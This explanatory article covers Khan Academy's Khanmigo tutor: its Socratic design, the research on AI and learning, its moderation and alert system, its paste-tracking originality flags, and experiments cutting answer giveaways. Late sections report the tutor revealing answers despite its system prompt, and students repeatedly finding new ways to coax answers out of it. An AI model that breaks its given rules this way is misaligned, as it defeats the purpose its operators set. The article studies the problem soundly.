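# Sal Khan's design philosophy for Khanmigo: Socratic tutoring and guardrails

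## 2022 to 2023: why Khan wanted a tutor that withholds answers

Khanmigo is an AI tutor for school students and an assistant for their teachers, launched in March 2023 by the American education nonprofit Khan Academy. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from text to produce replies in ordinary language. The first model it used was GPT-4 from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Khanmigo differs from a general chatbot mostly in that it should ask questions and give hints while holding back the final answer. This is called Socratic tutoring, after the Greek philosopher who taught by questioning people. Khanmigo also has other guardrails, which are rules, filters and adult oversight meant to keep it educational and safe. Teachers and parents can read a child's conversations, and software checks them for unsafe content. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, argues that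 AI belongs in schools with guardrails like these.

Khan's attachment to tutoring long predates the technology behind Khanmigo. In 2004, while working as a hedge-fund analyst in Boston, he taught maths remotely to a 12-year-old cousin in New Orleans. He told Masters of Scale in *Meet your kid’s new AI tutor* that she went from a remedial class to an accelerated one, and that he was soon teaching ten or fifteen cousins. The practice software and videos he made for them grew into Khan Academy.

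### First access to GPT-4

In the summer of 2022 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, emailed Khan to propose a collaboration. OpenAI had just finished training the model that became GPT-4, and ChatGPT was not yet public. In his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Khan said he had access "back in August" and did not sleep for two weeks. But a slide by Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, dates the "first peek" to September (DiCerbo, in *AI and Education*). Both dates could be right if Khan saw the model before most of his staff did.

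*Khan Academy's founder says AI 'coaches' will soon submit essays to teachers* (Sternlicht, 2023) quotes Khan on the team's reaction that first weekend: "This could be used to cheat." The model also got sums wrong and made up facts, and some colleagues wanted nothing to do with it. Khan told Masters of Scale that he had people write down each risk and design a feature to reduce it. The clearest example is a tutor that refuses to give answers.

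An early experiment with instructions made withholding answers look feasible. DiCerbo described it to the education writer Rick Hess in *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?* (Hess, 2025). In three sentences of plain English, the team told the model that it was a Socratic tutor, that the person writing was a student, and that it should lead the student to answers without supplying them. The model then began doing some of the things good tutors do. Developers normally put such instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the student types anything.

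The same trick would have achieved less with the previous model, GPT-3.5, because a tutor that cannot lay out the steps has little to offer except the answer. In Axios' *Sal Khan explains why GPT-4 is ready to be a tutor*, Khan said that GPT-3.5 could answer many maths questions but could not help break a problem into steps the way GPT-4 could.

Three sentences were far too few to make the behaviour reliable, since the model gave a different reply each time it got the same prompt. Khan Academy dropped its existing plans anyway. According to DiCerbo, the staff spent September and October deciding what to build, started serious work in November, and launched in March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. The launch was a limited pilot. OpenAI's *Khan Academy*, published that day, said early participants would watch for errors, especially in maths, and flag them for correction. In April, after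 schools in Newark, New Jersey, and Hobart, Indiana, had joined, Axios counted 425 teachers and students testing Khanmigo. Khan gave his TED audience a figure of "a few thousand people", which perhaps includes the donors who also had access.

### Khan's argument for withholding

Khan makes much the same case on stage and in his book *Brave New Words* (2024), and it starts with tutoring. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than students in ordinary classes. Khan says, in passages reproduced in *Review of Brave new words* (Garlikov, 2026), that such a gain would lift a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 96th, though on a normal curve it is nearer the 98th. Bloom called this the "2 sigma problem" because no school system could afford a tutor for every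 child. Children mostly go without one unless their families can pay.

GPT-4 can hold a tutor's side of a conversation at a cost no human tutor could match, but it normally answers what people ask. Khan objects to this in his launch post, *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*: "Nobody learns anything by being given the answer." In his view, students learn while they are stuck and working, which he calls "productive struggle", so a machine that removes the struggle also removes the learning. The machine therefore has to do what he thinks a good human tutor does, and send the work back to the student with a question.

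A hypothetical conversation shows the difference. A student has to solve 10 − 2(x + 3) = 14.

A student pastes the equation into a chatbot that simply gives answers. The chatbot correctly multiplies out the bracket to get 10 − 2x − 6 = 14, simplifies to 4 − 2x = 14, and reports that x = −5. The student copies this down, but the copied work doesn't show whether the student could have done any of it alone.

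A Socratic tutor responds to the same request by asking what the student would do first. The student writes 10 − 2x + 3 = 14, multiplying the x by −2 but forgetting the 3. The tutor leaves the error uncorrected and asks the student to try x = 1 in both the original left-hand side and the new one. The original gives 10 − 8 = 2 and the new one gives 11, so the two expressions cannot be equivalent. The tutor then asks what the −2 is multiplying. The student looks at the bracket again, writes 10 − 2x − 6 = 14, and gets to x = −5 alone. This takes several minutes longer, but it exposes a mistake that the student would have repeated on the next problem.

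Khan demonstrated almost exactly this error in his TED talk, using an example in which the student had failed to distribute a −2. The second kind of exchange is harder for the software, which must detect the wrong step without saying that it is wrong. Khan said that accuracy rose dramatically once the model wrote a private note before each reply, an idea from an OpenAI researcher. The note he showed contained instructions to ask how the student got to that step, without saying that the student had made a mistake.

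But Khan's own demonstrations are less strict than his slogan. In the same talk, a programming student asks why only one of two clouds is moving, and Khanmigo recommends adding a line inside the draw function that increases the right cloud's x variable by one pixel per frame. That leaves the student little to work out. Teachers can also switch off student mode and have the answer explained. The main design problem was how much help to give and when, and "don't give answers" settles only the easy cases.

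### The Turkish experiment

A proper test of the premise took place in the autumn of 2023, although not on Khanmigo. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The students came from about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades, and the main sample includes 839 of them. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

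Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes used their textbook and notes. Others used "GPT Base", GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest used "GPT Tutor", the same model with instructions to give hints, ask for the student's work so far, and never give the full solution.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
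| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Scores are out of 100, and each AI group's score is the no-AI average plus the researchers' estimated effect. Compared with the no-AI group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the no-AI group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor students' exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the no-AI group.

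Students with GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51 percent of the time. Its errors do not appear to explain the students' poor exam results, because the researchers found no evidence that the harm was greatest on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base had most often reasoned through wrongly. They concluded that students were using the chatbot as a "crutch" and copying without following the reasoning.

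This is good evidence for part of Khan's case, because an unrestricted chatbot hurt these students and a version of the same model that withheld solutions largely did not. But it does not show that the restricted tutor taught them anything extra. Students who used it scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, then did no better on the exam. The trial was large enough that, with the usual 95 percent margin around the estimate, an improvement of more than about two points out of 100 is unlikely. These students still believed they had done significantly better, which is a reason to be wary of judging a tutor by its users' opinions.

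The experiment also tested withholding and better information together. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues), the earlier version of the paper, includes the prompts, which show that GPT Tutor had the correct solution to every problem and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, while GPT Base had neither. The better information probably accounts for a fair share of GPT Tutor's large practice gain. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". They did so in one school over a short period, and a better tutor might do more.

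Later research suggests that the harm is real but less universal than it first appeared. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ordinary AI tools, with no tutoring restrictions, scored 0.21 SD higher on an unaided test a week later. Most of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things. The small group who had it do the writing for them handed in better essays but had lost that advantage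 a week later. This last comparison is weaker than the main result because students chose how to use the AI.

Some students with an unrestricted chatbot will ask it to explain, so the claim that "nobody learns anything by being given the answer" is too strong. But the Turkish teenagers, who had a problem set to do and a grade at stake, mostly asked for the answer, and they are much more like the students Khan was designing for.

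### Warner's objection

John Warner, a columnist who taught for more than twenty years, has objections to Khanmigo more basic than whether it gives hints or answers. In Bailey and Warner's *AI Tutors*, a forum on Khan's book in the Winter 2025 issue of the magazine *Education Next*, he places it in a long line of failed teaching machines. Sidney Pressey's "Automatic Teacher" of the 1920s rewarded correct answers with candy. In the 1950s, B. F. Skinner tried to apply to children what he had learned from training pigeons. IBM spent five years on a personalized tutor built around Watson and gave up in 2017. To Warner, the only new thing about Khanmigo is that it produces fluent replies. The earlier machines failed because students did not engage with them, he argues, not because they lacked fluency. He cites the education writer Laurence Holt, who observed that only about 5 percent of students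 use online maths programs as recommended, and notes that Khan's book offers no data on how students actually use Khanmigo. He also doubts that a language model can exercise judgment, as a teacher does when a student claims to understand but looks confused.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sides with Khan. He argues that earlier technologies gave people access to information while generative AI gives them access to expertise, and that the flaws of the 2023 models are a poor guide to how later ones will perform. He cites a trial in Ghana, where students who used a maths tutor called Rori over WhatsApp for an hour a week made gains he equates with an extra year of learning, and another in a Harvard physics course, where a custom chatbot roughly doubled learning gains. He also cites the Turkish experiment and credits its safeguards with largely removing the harm.

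Bailey lists that last item as evidence that AI tutors are effective, but the safeguarded tutor did not raise exam scores, and none of the trials he lists tested Khanmigo. He also concedes that intensive human tutoring had strong results in small studies, but that those results have been hard to repeat at scale. Bailey sees this as a reason to try AI tutors, though it is equally a reason not to expect any tutor to produce the gain of two standard deviations that Bloom reported.

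Still, Warner's history supports his argument less than he claims. Pressey's machine could not ask a child why she had written 10 − 2x + 3, and Warner says teachers are there to find out how a student is thinking. His point about engagement is much harder to rebut. Withholding answers makes that problem worse, because a Socratic tutor is useless to a student who will not reply, whereas an answer machine needs only the question. Garlikov, who accepts Khan's main claim about AI tutoring, points out that the learners Khan knows best came to his website and his schools already wanting to learn. Khan said in 2024 that about 20 percent of students took to Khanmigo straight away.

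## 2023 onward: the guardrails and Khan's case that they make AI safe for schools

Withholding answers addressed only one of the risks that Khan's staff listed in 2022. A child might also type something violent into the chat, confide in it, or get wrong information from it, and Khan Academy needed a way to rank these risks.

Khan Academy combined two existing frameworks. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education had published nine tenets for AI in schools: educational goals, assessment, administration and workload, equity, learner autonomy, privacy, transparency and accountability, informed participation, and ethical design. As Khan Academy points out, these tenets do not specify what a developer should do, so it also used the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Khan Academy broke each tenet into specific requirements. The first tenet,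 on educational goals, has four, including mechanisms to prevent non-educational uses of the AI (requirement 1.4). For each new feature, staff look for ways it could fall short of the requirements, then separately rate the likelihood and potential damage of each risk as low, medium or high.

Khan Academy's own example comes from the 2023 launch. Under requirement 1.4 the team listed "inappropriate or harmful uses" and rated the risk high for both likelihood and impact if they did nothing. They had no direct evidence for either rating, because they knew of no earlier tool that let students converse with a generative model. They estimated from what they had seen in Khan Academy's discussion forums and what their support staff knew of other online spaces. Two high ratings put the risk among those they had to reduce before launch, so they listed countermeasures:

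- software that checks messages, and an automatic alert to an adult when it finds a problem
- transcripts that parents and teachers can read
- the power to disable an account
- "red-teaming", in which staff deliberately try to make the AI misbehave
- terms of service that forbid non-educational use

With these in place, the team estimated that both ratings would fall to medium. Khan Academy says that this "has turned out to be the case", and that most misuse comes from children who are testing the limits and move on once the conversation stops.

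This is a sensible way to decide what to build first, but weak evidence that the result is safe. The people who chose the countermeasures also graded them, and Khan Academy gives no counts of harmful conversations to support the "medium" rating. It also uses its own scale, and notes that what it calls high risk would be low risk by regulators' standards.

### What the guardrails do in 2026

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), by Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues at Khan Academy, describes moderation of student messages as the "primary guardrail". When a student asks for help with an exercise, the software checks the message before addressing the maths. DiCerbo explained the method in AI for Education's webinar *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*. Every interaction gets a score for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and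 Khan Academy sets a threshold for each category. Setting the thresholds is partly a matter of judgment. DiCerbo said that Khan Academy wants to flag conversations about guns, but that a student writing an essay on the weapons of World War II has to be able to mention them.

Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* gives the rule of thumb that students should write only what they could say aloud in a classroom with elementary pupils present. This standard, which is strict for a 17-year-old, rules out profanity, bullying, sexual content and references to harm, even as a joke.

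Adults can also read the rest of the chat history, where a red notice marks each flagged conversation. Khan Academy tells every child this in advance, so the history probably works partly as a deterrent.

Khanmigo also has a daily usage limit because, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*, replies become repetitive or the conversation drifts away from schoolwork in long sessions. It confines students to a set of activities, such as tutoring, debates and story-writing, that Khan Academy is more confident will work as intended. DiCerbo said that some students opened the activity for talking to historical figures and tried to get Pythagoras to do their maths homework, after which her team had to make the whole site more resistant to such requests.

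Khan Academy lets only adults sign up on their own. Someone under 18 can get access through a school district that partners with Khan Academy, through a parent who links the child's account, or through a teacher who assigns an essay in Writing Coach, its essay-writing tool. Schools can also switch the AI off altogether.

### One flagged message

Suppose a ninth-grader with six classes has Khanmigo through her school district. One evening, outside any assignment, she types something that suggests she may hurt herself. The moderation software scores the message above the threshold for self-harm. Khanmigo stops the conversation and directs her to the community standards, and the system notifies adults at her school by email and on the platform. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains which adults are notified.

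| Situation | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|
| A district student is working on a Khanmigo assignment | The teacher who assigned it |
| A district student is not working on an assignment | The primary teacher of every class the district has synced |
| The flag is severe and the district has opted in | Designated administrators, as well as teachers |
| A district student also has a linked parent | School staff only, though the parent can find the flag in the chat history |
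| The child has access through a parent | The parent |

So an alert about this student's message could go to six teachers, including some who hardly know her, but not to their co-teachers. If she had been working on an assignment, only the teacher who set it would have received the alert.

Administrators may be alerted when OpenAI's moderation tool gives a chat a high-confidence score for severe content, such as violent threats or signs of self-harm. But Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* warns that no administrator receives these alerts by default. Unless someone in the district has manually added one to the recipient list, only teachers are alerted.

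Emails to administrators clearly label serious issues, but emails to teachers have the same format whatever the severity, so a serious alert looks like one for a swear word. A teacher who has opened twenty alerts about swearing may well leave the next one until later, and in a district with no administrator on the list, nobody else will have received it. The student's linked parents get no alert. They would have to open her chat history or wait for the school to call. Putting the severity in the subject line of teachers' emails would be an easy improvement, since the system already makes the distinction for administrators.

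Khan Academy does not store the pictures that students upload, so if the software flags one, the adult receives a detailed description written by AI instead of the image. This keeps sensitive photographs of children off Khan Academy's servers, but an adult who suspects that the software misread a picture has no image to check the description against.

### Khan's case against bans

Khan opposed banning ChatGPT in schools before Khanmigo was public. In February 2023, soon after New York City's schools banned it, he told Klein (2023), in *Sal Khan to Schools*, that he was "definitely anti-ban". He argued that probably every job would come to involve language models, so an effective ban would put students at a disadvantage. He mentioned that in the week of New York's ban, the AI company Anthropic had advertised a $275,000-a-year job writing prompts. He suggested more in-class writing to limit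 cheating. He was defending the use of ChatGPT itself, so his argument did not depend on guardrails.

The guardrails became Khan's answer to schools that saw AI as a way to cheat. In an interview with Carlson (2025), *A Conversation with Sal Khan*, he said his team had seen what the technology could do and decided it only needed "the right guardrails". It must not be a cheating tool, it had to be Socratic, and educators had to be able to see what students did with it.

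By 2026 Khan was also objecting to AI bans as unfair. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he writes that families with time and money will always find good tutoring for their children at home, so a school that bans AI is putting up "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape" that shuts out the students with the fewest resources. He says Khanmigo offers the guardrails and teacher oversight that schools need.

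The dispute has grown since then. In December 2026, Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* on efforts across the United States to ban AI in schools, and on New York parents who want a moratorium. One parent, Kelly Clancy, compared classrooms without meaningful guardrails to "the Wild West". Khan would presumably agree with her about the guardrails. He also has some support on whether bans can work. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, writes in *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First* that she expects students to use AI whether or not schools ban it. But students' ability to get around a ban is a reason to teach them about AI,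 not evidence that any particular tutor is worth having.

The bigger weakness in the fairness argument is that it depends on the tutor helping students learn. If the tutor doesn't help, a school that withholds it from poorer students hasn't widened any gap in learning. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that in a two-year trial in Tennessee, Khanmigo added nothing to the gains from ordinary Khan Academy practice. The argument would be much stronger if a later version did better.

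Khan told Barshay that he did not regret releasing the tutor before he knew whether it was effective. He was confident that the early release did "no harm" because Khan Academy had worked hard to protect students' data, keep conversations safe, prevent cheating and limit false statements by the AI. He was describing effort, and the evidence on whether it worked differs for cheating, harmful content and errors.

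### Less cheating

Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?* lists cheating as misuse, and a student who breaks the guidelines can lose access. Khanmigo is also designed to refuse to help with cheating, but it does so inconsistently. A student who is refused can use ChatGPT instead, so a strict tutor does not necessarily reduce cheating overall. Khan can fairly claim only that his tutor gives students little extra help with cheating.

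Khan has tried to go further with essays. In December 2023 he described to Sternlicht a plan for the AI to give the teacher a student's essay with an account of how the student had written it, how long it took, and how many classmates had struggled with similar parts. Much of this now exists in Writing Coach. Students work through the assignment, an outline, a draft, a completeness check and a revision. Khanmigo comments along the way but will not write any of it. AVID Open Access' *Khan Academy's Writing Coach* describes a teacher's report that shows which steps the student completed, how long the student spent on each, and which suggestions the student acted on.

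It also shows pasted text. According to Khan Academy's *How does the originality flag work?*, pasting more than 10 words into the thesis or 15 to 50 words into the essay raises a "questionable" flag. Pasting more than 50 words raises a "critical" flag, as do any two smaller flags together. The flag remains even if the student deletes the text, and nobody tells the student about the flag.

Khan dismisses software that claims to detect AI writing as "snake oil", and told Carlson that such tools have false positive rates of 40 to 50 percent. A record of pasting is also a poor guide to who cheated, although it does show something that happened and that the teacher can ask about. A student who pastes in 60 words of her own that she drafted in Microsoft Word gets a critical flag, and so does one who pastes two 20-word quotations. A student who reads a chatbot's essay off a phone and types it out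 gets no flag, though the time spent on each step might look odd. Hiding the flags from students makes things worse for the honest ones, who cannot explain a flag they do not know about.

Some teachers will not have these records. DiCerbo said a good number of teachers liked the AI's feedback on drafts but wanted to keep the early stages, such as brainstorming, in the classroom. Writing Coach lets them assign feedback alone, but those assignments do not include originality flags.

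### Less harmful content, and more false alarms

In August 2023 the *Boston Globe* published *Will AI be monitoring kids in their classrooms?*, an opinion piece by Albert Fox Cahn and Shruthi Sriram of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group in New York. They argued that schools were so worried about how students might use AI that they had neglected how it might harm students, including through surveillance. An earlier school surveillance system, Gaggle, had flagged students for using the word "gay". A child who tells Khanmigo "this assignment is going to kill me" might set off a self-harm alert, leading to a psychological intervention or even a police investigation. They thought neurodivergent students were especially at risk, because software trained on "normal" and "at risk" students could treat their differences as signs of danger. They also argued that a wrongly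 flagged child cannot prove that she was never a threat. They wanted schools to pause until someone had shown that such systems were effective and non-discriminatory.

This argument rests partly on Cahn and Sriram's guess that Khan Academy was probably using software that predicts which students will harm themselves. The system DiCerbo describes scores the content of messages and makes no predictions about the child. The point about false alarms still holds, because Khan Academy's own list of things to flag includes joking references to harm.

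Khan Academy accepts that its system will sometimes flag appropriate content, and says it designed the system to put safety first. Its support team reviews all the flags every morning and checks a random sample of unflagged conversations for anything the software missed. Users can contact support about a mistaken flag, and people who have lost access can fill out an appeal form. These are real safeguards, but the email goes out automatically, so teachers may read it before a reviewer decides that a student who said an assignment would kill her was exaggerating.

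The rate of false alarms matters a great deal because serious messages are presumably rare. DiCerbo speaks of hundreds of thousands of interactions a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students send 200,000 messages in a day and 20 of them show a child in real danger. A filter that catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 200 of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of its alerts would be about a child in danger. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but would probably miss more of the 20.

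Khan Academy does not appear to have published the real figures. Udeshi and colleagues mention that it has systems to measure moderation and bias but call them "outside the scope" of their paper, although they give error rates for the software that grades the tutoring. Khan may be right that the chats are safe, but without error rates for moderation, schools and others outside Khan Academy cannot tell whether it flags too much or too little, or whether it flags some groups of students more than others.

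### Fewer errors, and the problem of trust

Khan Academy's spokesperson told Cahn and Sriram that users had reported factual errors, such as made-up facts or wrong arithmetic, in less than 2 percent of interactions. The true error rate was almost certainly higher, because students have to notice an error to report it, and they ask for help with things they do not yet understand.

Common Sense Media's *Khanmigo*, an independent assessment that Khan Academy proudly cites, praises the tutor's risk frameworks and restricted set of activities. But it also explains why users might miss more errors in Khanmigo than elsewhere. People come to Khan Academy to learn and they trust its lessons, and Khanmigo appears among them. The reviewers concluded that this makes people less likely to realise that they should check its replies, however many reminders they see. Khan's case for guardrails has the same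 side effect, since a parent who hears that a tutor is safe for schools will probably assume that it is also accurate.

The reviewers were particularly worried about the simulated historical figures, which speak in the first person and sound authentic. Their replies are speculation, and they could shape how children think of real people. Tight limits did not solve this problem. Cahn and Sriram describe a *Washington Post* interview with Khanmigo's version of Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and led others to freedom. The bot shut down when asked about reparations, yet it repeated quotations that people often misattribute to her.

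Khan Academy responds mostly by warning people. Its guidelines tell students to check Khanmigo's answers against textbooks and not take them at face value. But a 12-year-old typing in a worksheet question is unlikely to see one of the most useful warnings. DiCerbo said in the webinar that the tutor is significantly more accurate on Khan Academy's own problems, where the software gives it the answer and a worked solution, than on problems students bring from elsewhere. When the host, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked whether Khan Academy tells people this, DiCerbo said it does so largely outside the product, in blog posts and through staff who work with school districts.

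## 2024 to 2026: making the tutor keep to its rule

Giving Khanmigo the correct answers to Khan Academy's own exercises makes it more accurate, but it also puts each answer in the same text as the instruction not to reveal it. The language model uses all of that text to generate a reply, and it sometimes gave students the answer anyway. By 2026 Khan Academy was counting these failures automatically and testing fixes on live conversations.

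Udeshi and colleagues define a giveaway as the tutor revealing the final answer to an exercise before the student has submitted an attempt. This is narrower than "don't give answers", because the tutor can work through every step except the last without breaking the rule, and can discuss the whole solution once the student has submitted an attempt. Students who get no help from the tutor can also use the pre-written hints on the exercise page, which walk them through the solution.

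### From a student's message to a reply

When a student in a maths course types a line of working into the chat beside an exercise, moderation software first checks it for unsafe content. Then a separate language model, which Khan Academy calls the Math Agent, looks for errors in the student's maths. It can run calculations using Python code. The software adds the Math Agent's findings to the text that the main model reads before writing a reply.

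Khan Academy needed a separate checker because language models were bad at arithmetic. DiCerbo explains in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that a model predicts the most probable next number instead of calculating it, and the most probable number is sometimes wrong. Besides having the correct answer, a tutor has to judge whatever the student wrote. Shawn Jansepar, who led Khan Academy's AI work, described another step in a conference talk, *Scaling AI in Education* (Jansepar, 2024). One call to the model worked out how the student might have reached a wrong answer, and a second call decided how to respond. He said this helped substantially but gave no figure.

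All this checking makes the student wait. When Khan Academy told the Math Agent to stay under 50 words, the typical time to a complete reply fell by about a third. The length of the Math Agent's notes also affected whether the tutor gave away answers.

### Counting giveaways

Khan Academy has too many conversations for its staff to read, so another language model, the "judge", checks whether the tutor gave the answer away. Udeshi and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human experts. The judge wrongly flagged 3 percent of the cases where the tutor had kept to the rule, and missed 29 percent of the cases where it had given the answer away.

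As with the safety flags, false alarms matter more when real cases are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor gives away the answer in 60 of 1,000 conversations. The judge catches about 43 of these and wrongly flags about 28 of the other 940, for a total of 71. If a fix then leaves only 9 real giveaways, the judge catches about 6 and wrongly flags about 30, for a total of 36. Real giveaways have fallen by 85 percent, but the judge's count has only halved. Udeshi and colleagues rightly correct their results for the judge's known errors, but their largest reductions then depend heavily on the 3 percent false-alarm rate being accurate.

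Khan Academy also tests changes on a set of 63 real cases before students see them. To build it, staff took a random sample of Khanmigo's replies, had the judge pick out giveaways, and kept those where a human expert agreed. The set therefore contains only past failures, and a new version that avoids most of them might still fail in conversations that the old version handled well. The new version might not even be better on these cases, because the model's replies vary between runs and the old version would probably also get some of the 63 right on a second try. The set also leaves out giveaways that the judge tends to miss, and each test covers a single reply, with no student to push back. Khan Academy uses these cases as a first check and relies on live experiments for the rest.

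### What the live experiments found

A live experiment usually runs for one or two weeks and assigns each conversation at random to the old or new version. Khan Academy cares most about next-item correctness and cognitive engagement, and treats giveaways as a secondary measure. Next-item correctness is how often a student who used the tutor gets the following question right without its help. A different judge model rates cognitive engagement, which is whether the student reasons with the tutor or just asks for the answer.

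| Change | Answer giveaways | Cognitive engagement | Next-item correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Agent gives less guidance | −85.5% ± 5.6 | −18.1% ± 7.5 | – |
| Tutor sees the student's mastery level | −55.2% ± 7.4 | – | – |
| Tutor moves from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | −96.7% ± 4.7 | – | – |
| Math Agent moves from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | – | +19.3% ± 12.1 | +3.4% ± 3.4 |
| Tutor sees mastery of earlier skills and gives a worked example | – | – | +2.7% ± 2.5 |
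| Tutor sees the student's recent attempts | – | – | +3.4% ± 3.8 |

The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, and a dash means that Udeshi and colleagues list no significant change. They report relative changes without the starting rates, so a cut of 96.7 percent could mean that giveaways fell from 30 percent of conversations to 1 percent, or from 3 percent to 0.1 percent. Schools would care much more about the first. The top of that margin is also above 100 percent, which is impossible for a cut. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4.1 gave away very few answers during the test.

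The Math Agent experiment helps explain why the original instruction was not enough. According to Khan Academy's account, the Math Agent had been working out the remaining steps to the solution as well as checking the student's work. Udeshi and colleagues believe that this guidance diluted the system prompt, so that a program added to make the tutor accurate made it worse at withholding answers. Khan Academy reports a 50 percent cut in giveaways for what looks like the same test. Both figures could be right if the 50 percent is the judge's uncorrected count, as in the invented example above.

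But cognitive engagement fell by 18.1 percent when the tutor gave away fewer answers, and conversations grew 7.7 percent longer. Udeshi and colleagues had the impression that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. This is a good reason not to treat longer conversations as a sign of learning. Khan Academy says that quality "held steady" in its tests of a faster Math Agent, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in engagement.

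No gain in next-item correctness is listed for any of the three changes that sharply reduced giveaways. Noise could be obscuring a small gain, but these results give no sign that stricter adherence to the rule helped students with the next question. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, makes the same point about the whole field: a tutor's adherence to a limit on help is not evidence that the learner benefits.

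The gains in next-item correctness came from other changes, and they are small. The margin on the last one runs from −0.4 to +7.2 percent, which includes zero. Khan Academy adopts a change if it has an estimated 95 percent chance of beating the old version and does no harm on other measures. It puts the chance at 97.5 percent for this change, though the published margin implies something closer to 96. The rule is sensible for improving a product, since adopting a change that has no effect does little harm, but passing it is weaker evidence of learning. If Khan Academy tested 40 useless changes, about two would pass on any one measure by luck, and it ran more than 40 experiments in five months. Udeshi and colleagues put the cumulative gains at 10 percent for next-item correctness and 14 percent for cognitive engagement, but some of that may be luck. Next-item correctness also leaves out any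 student who gives up before the next question.

The reductions in giveaways do not fully last, either. Udeshi and colleagues found that after each improvement, some students quickly discovered new ways to coax the answer out of the tutor, which erased some of the gain but not all of it. An experiment that ends after a week or two will miss much of this, so the percentages in the table probably overstate the lasting effect.

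### The assistance dilemma

Researchers who study tutoring software call the underlying problem the "assistance dilemma". A tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck, but not so much that it does the student's thinking. The giveaway rate measures only whether the tutor gives too much help.

Udeshi and colleagues give an example from an exercise on multiplying two-digit numbers. The method is to split each number into tens and ones, multiply the parts separately, and add up the results. A student says that they don't know how to do the problem. The old version of the tutor says "let's start with step 1" and asks for 30 times 40. The new version, which knows how well the student has mastered earlier skills, suggests a review and works through 23 × 14:

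- split the numbers into 20 + 3 and 10 + 4
- multiply the parts to get 200, 80, 30 and 12
- add these to get 322

It then invites the student to try the original question.

Neither reply breaks the rule. The first looks more Socratic, but the student may learn less from it, because they can answer 1,200 without knowing why the tutor chose 30 and 40. This student needs to learn how to split up the numbers, and the tutor has already started doing that for them. The worked example gives the complete answer to a different problem and leaves the student to do all of their own.

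The new version raised next-item correctness by 2.7 percent, though the test cannot separate the effect of the worked example from that of the advice to review earlier skills. The result is consistent with research on human tutors. In *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that expert tutors often begin with indirect cues, then give more direct help, such as a worked example, when the student gets stuck.

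### Generic questions for thoughtful answers

A tutor can only choose the right amount of help if it knows what the student already understands. In early 2024 Dan Meyer, who works on maths teaching at the education company Amplify, found that Khanmigo was bad at judging this. Amplify sells its own maths products, but anyone with access to Khanmigo could have repeated his test. For *Khanmigo Doesn't Love Kids*, he opened an exercise that asked for the equation of a line (the answer was y = (2/3)x + 4). He typed in gibberish and asked for help, and Khanmigo asked whether he knew what the slope was.

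Then he entered y = (3/2)x + 4, which has the right intercept but the slope upside down. Students who make this common mistake understand most of the problem. Khanmigo asked whether he knew the slope-intercept form of a line, although he had just written his answer in it. He tried about a dozen times and kept getting generic questions. One reply asked him for the y-intercept, which he had got right. When he asked teachers on Twitter what they would say to this student, dozens replied, and every one began with something the student already knew.

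Meyer guessed that Khan Academy was not passing the student's answer to the model. He gave the answer to the older GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT and told it to point out what was correct before offering guidance. It acknowledged the intercept and asked about the slope, so the fix did not require a better model.

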